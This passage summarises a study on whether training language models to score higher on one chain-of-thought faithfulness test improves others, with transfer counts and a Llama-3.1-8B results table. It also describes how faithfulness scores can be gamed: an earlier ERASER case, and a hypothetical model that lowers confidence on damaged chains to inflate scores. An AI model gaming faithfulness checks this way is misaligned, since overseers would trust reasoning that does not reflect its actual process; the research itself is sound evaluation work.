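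If several scores measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on OpenBookQA and LogiQA with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters:

1. Sample 40 chains for each question and score them with one test.
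2. Keep the chains with the highest and lowest scores.
3. Train the model either to imitate the high-scoring chain or to prefer it to the low-scoring one.
4. Have the trained model write new chains, and score these with all the tests.

The training targets were scores from four text edits (early answering, inserted mistakes, filler and paraphrasing) and from unlearning. Training on one text-edit score improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Random changes would produce about 36 improvements on each dataset. The scores are therefore related, but improving one often fails to improve another.

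The results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA show how uneven the transfer is. Higher is better except for paraphrasing, where zero is best:

| Trained on | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
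| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Early answering and filler, combined | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Training on inserted mistakes nearly doubled that score but left the early-answering score almost unchanged. It also worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases across both datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests conflict, since only the paraphrase score improves when the answer stays the same. The model in the last row, made by adding the weight changes from two separate training runs, has by far the highest early-answering and filler scores in the table, and the worst paraphrase score.

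Training on unlearning transferred more consistently. It improved the other scores in 24 of 30 cases on each dataset, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Without one Llama model whose scores mostly fell after training, the LogiQA count is 23 of 25. These counts include CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that matter for the chain with those that matter for the answer. Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as a training target, but it took about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering.

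Hsia and colleagues gamed the ERASER scores without changing the explanations, so the gains could not reflect better explanations. Sun and colleagues changed the chains themselves, so some of their gains may be real. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose with every training target, and in the chains they inspected, the reasoning more often supported the final answer after training.

Even so, higher scores on several tests do not rule out gaming. A model could learn to lower its confidence whenever a chain looks damaged, which would raise its early-answering, filler and mistake scores together even if its intact chains described its reasoning no better. Hsia and colleagues' case detector exploited erased text in much the same way. If the model also treated rewording as damage, its paraphrase score would get worse, as the combined model's did. Sun and colleagues did not test for this, and they say their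 experiment measures agreement between scores but does not establish that any of them is valid. Running the trained models on pairs of explanations from edited models would be a more direct check.
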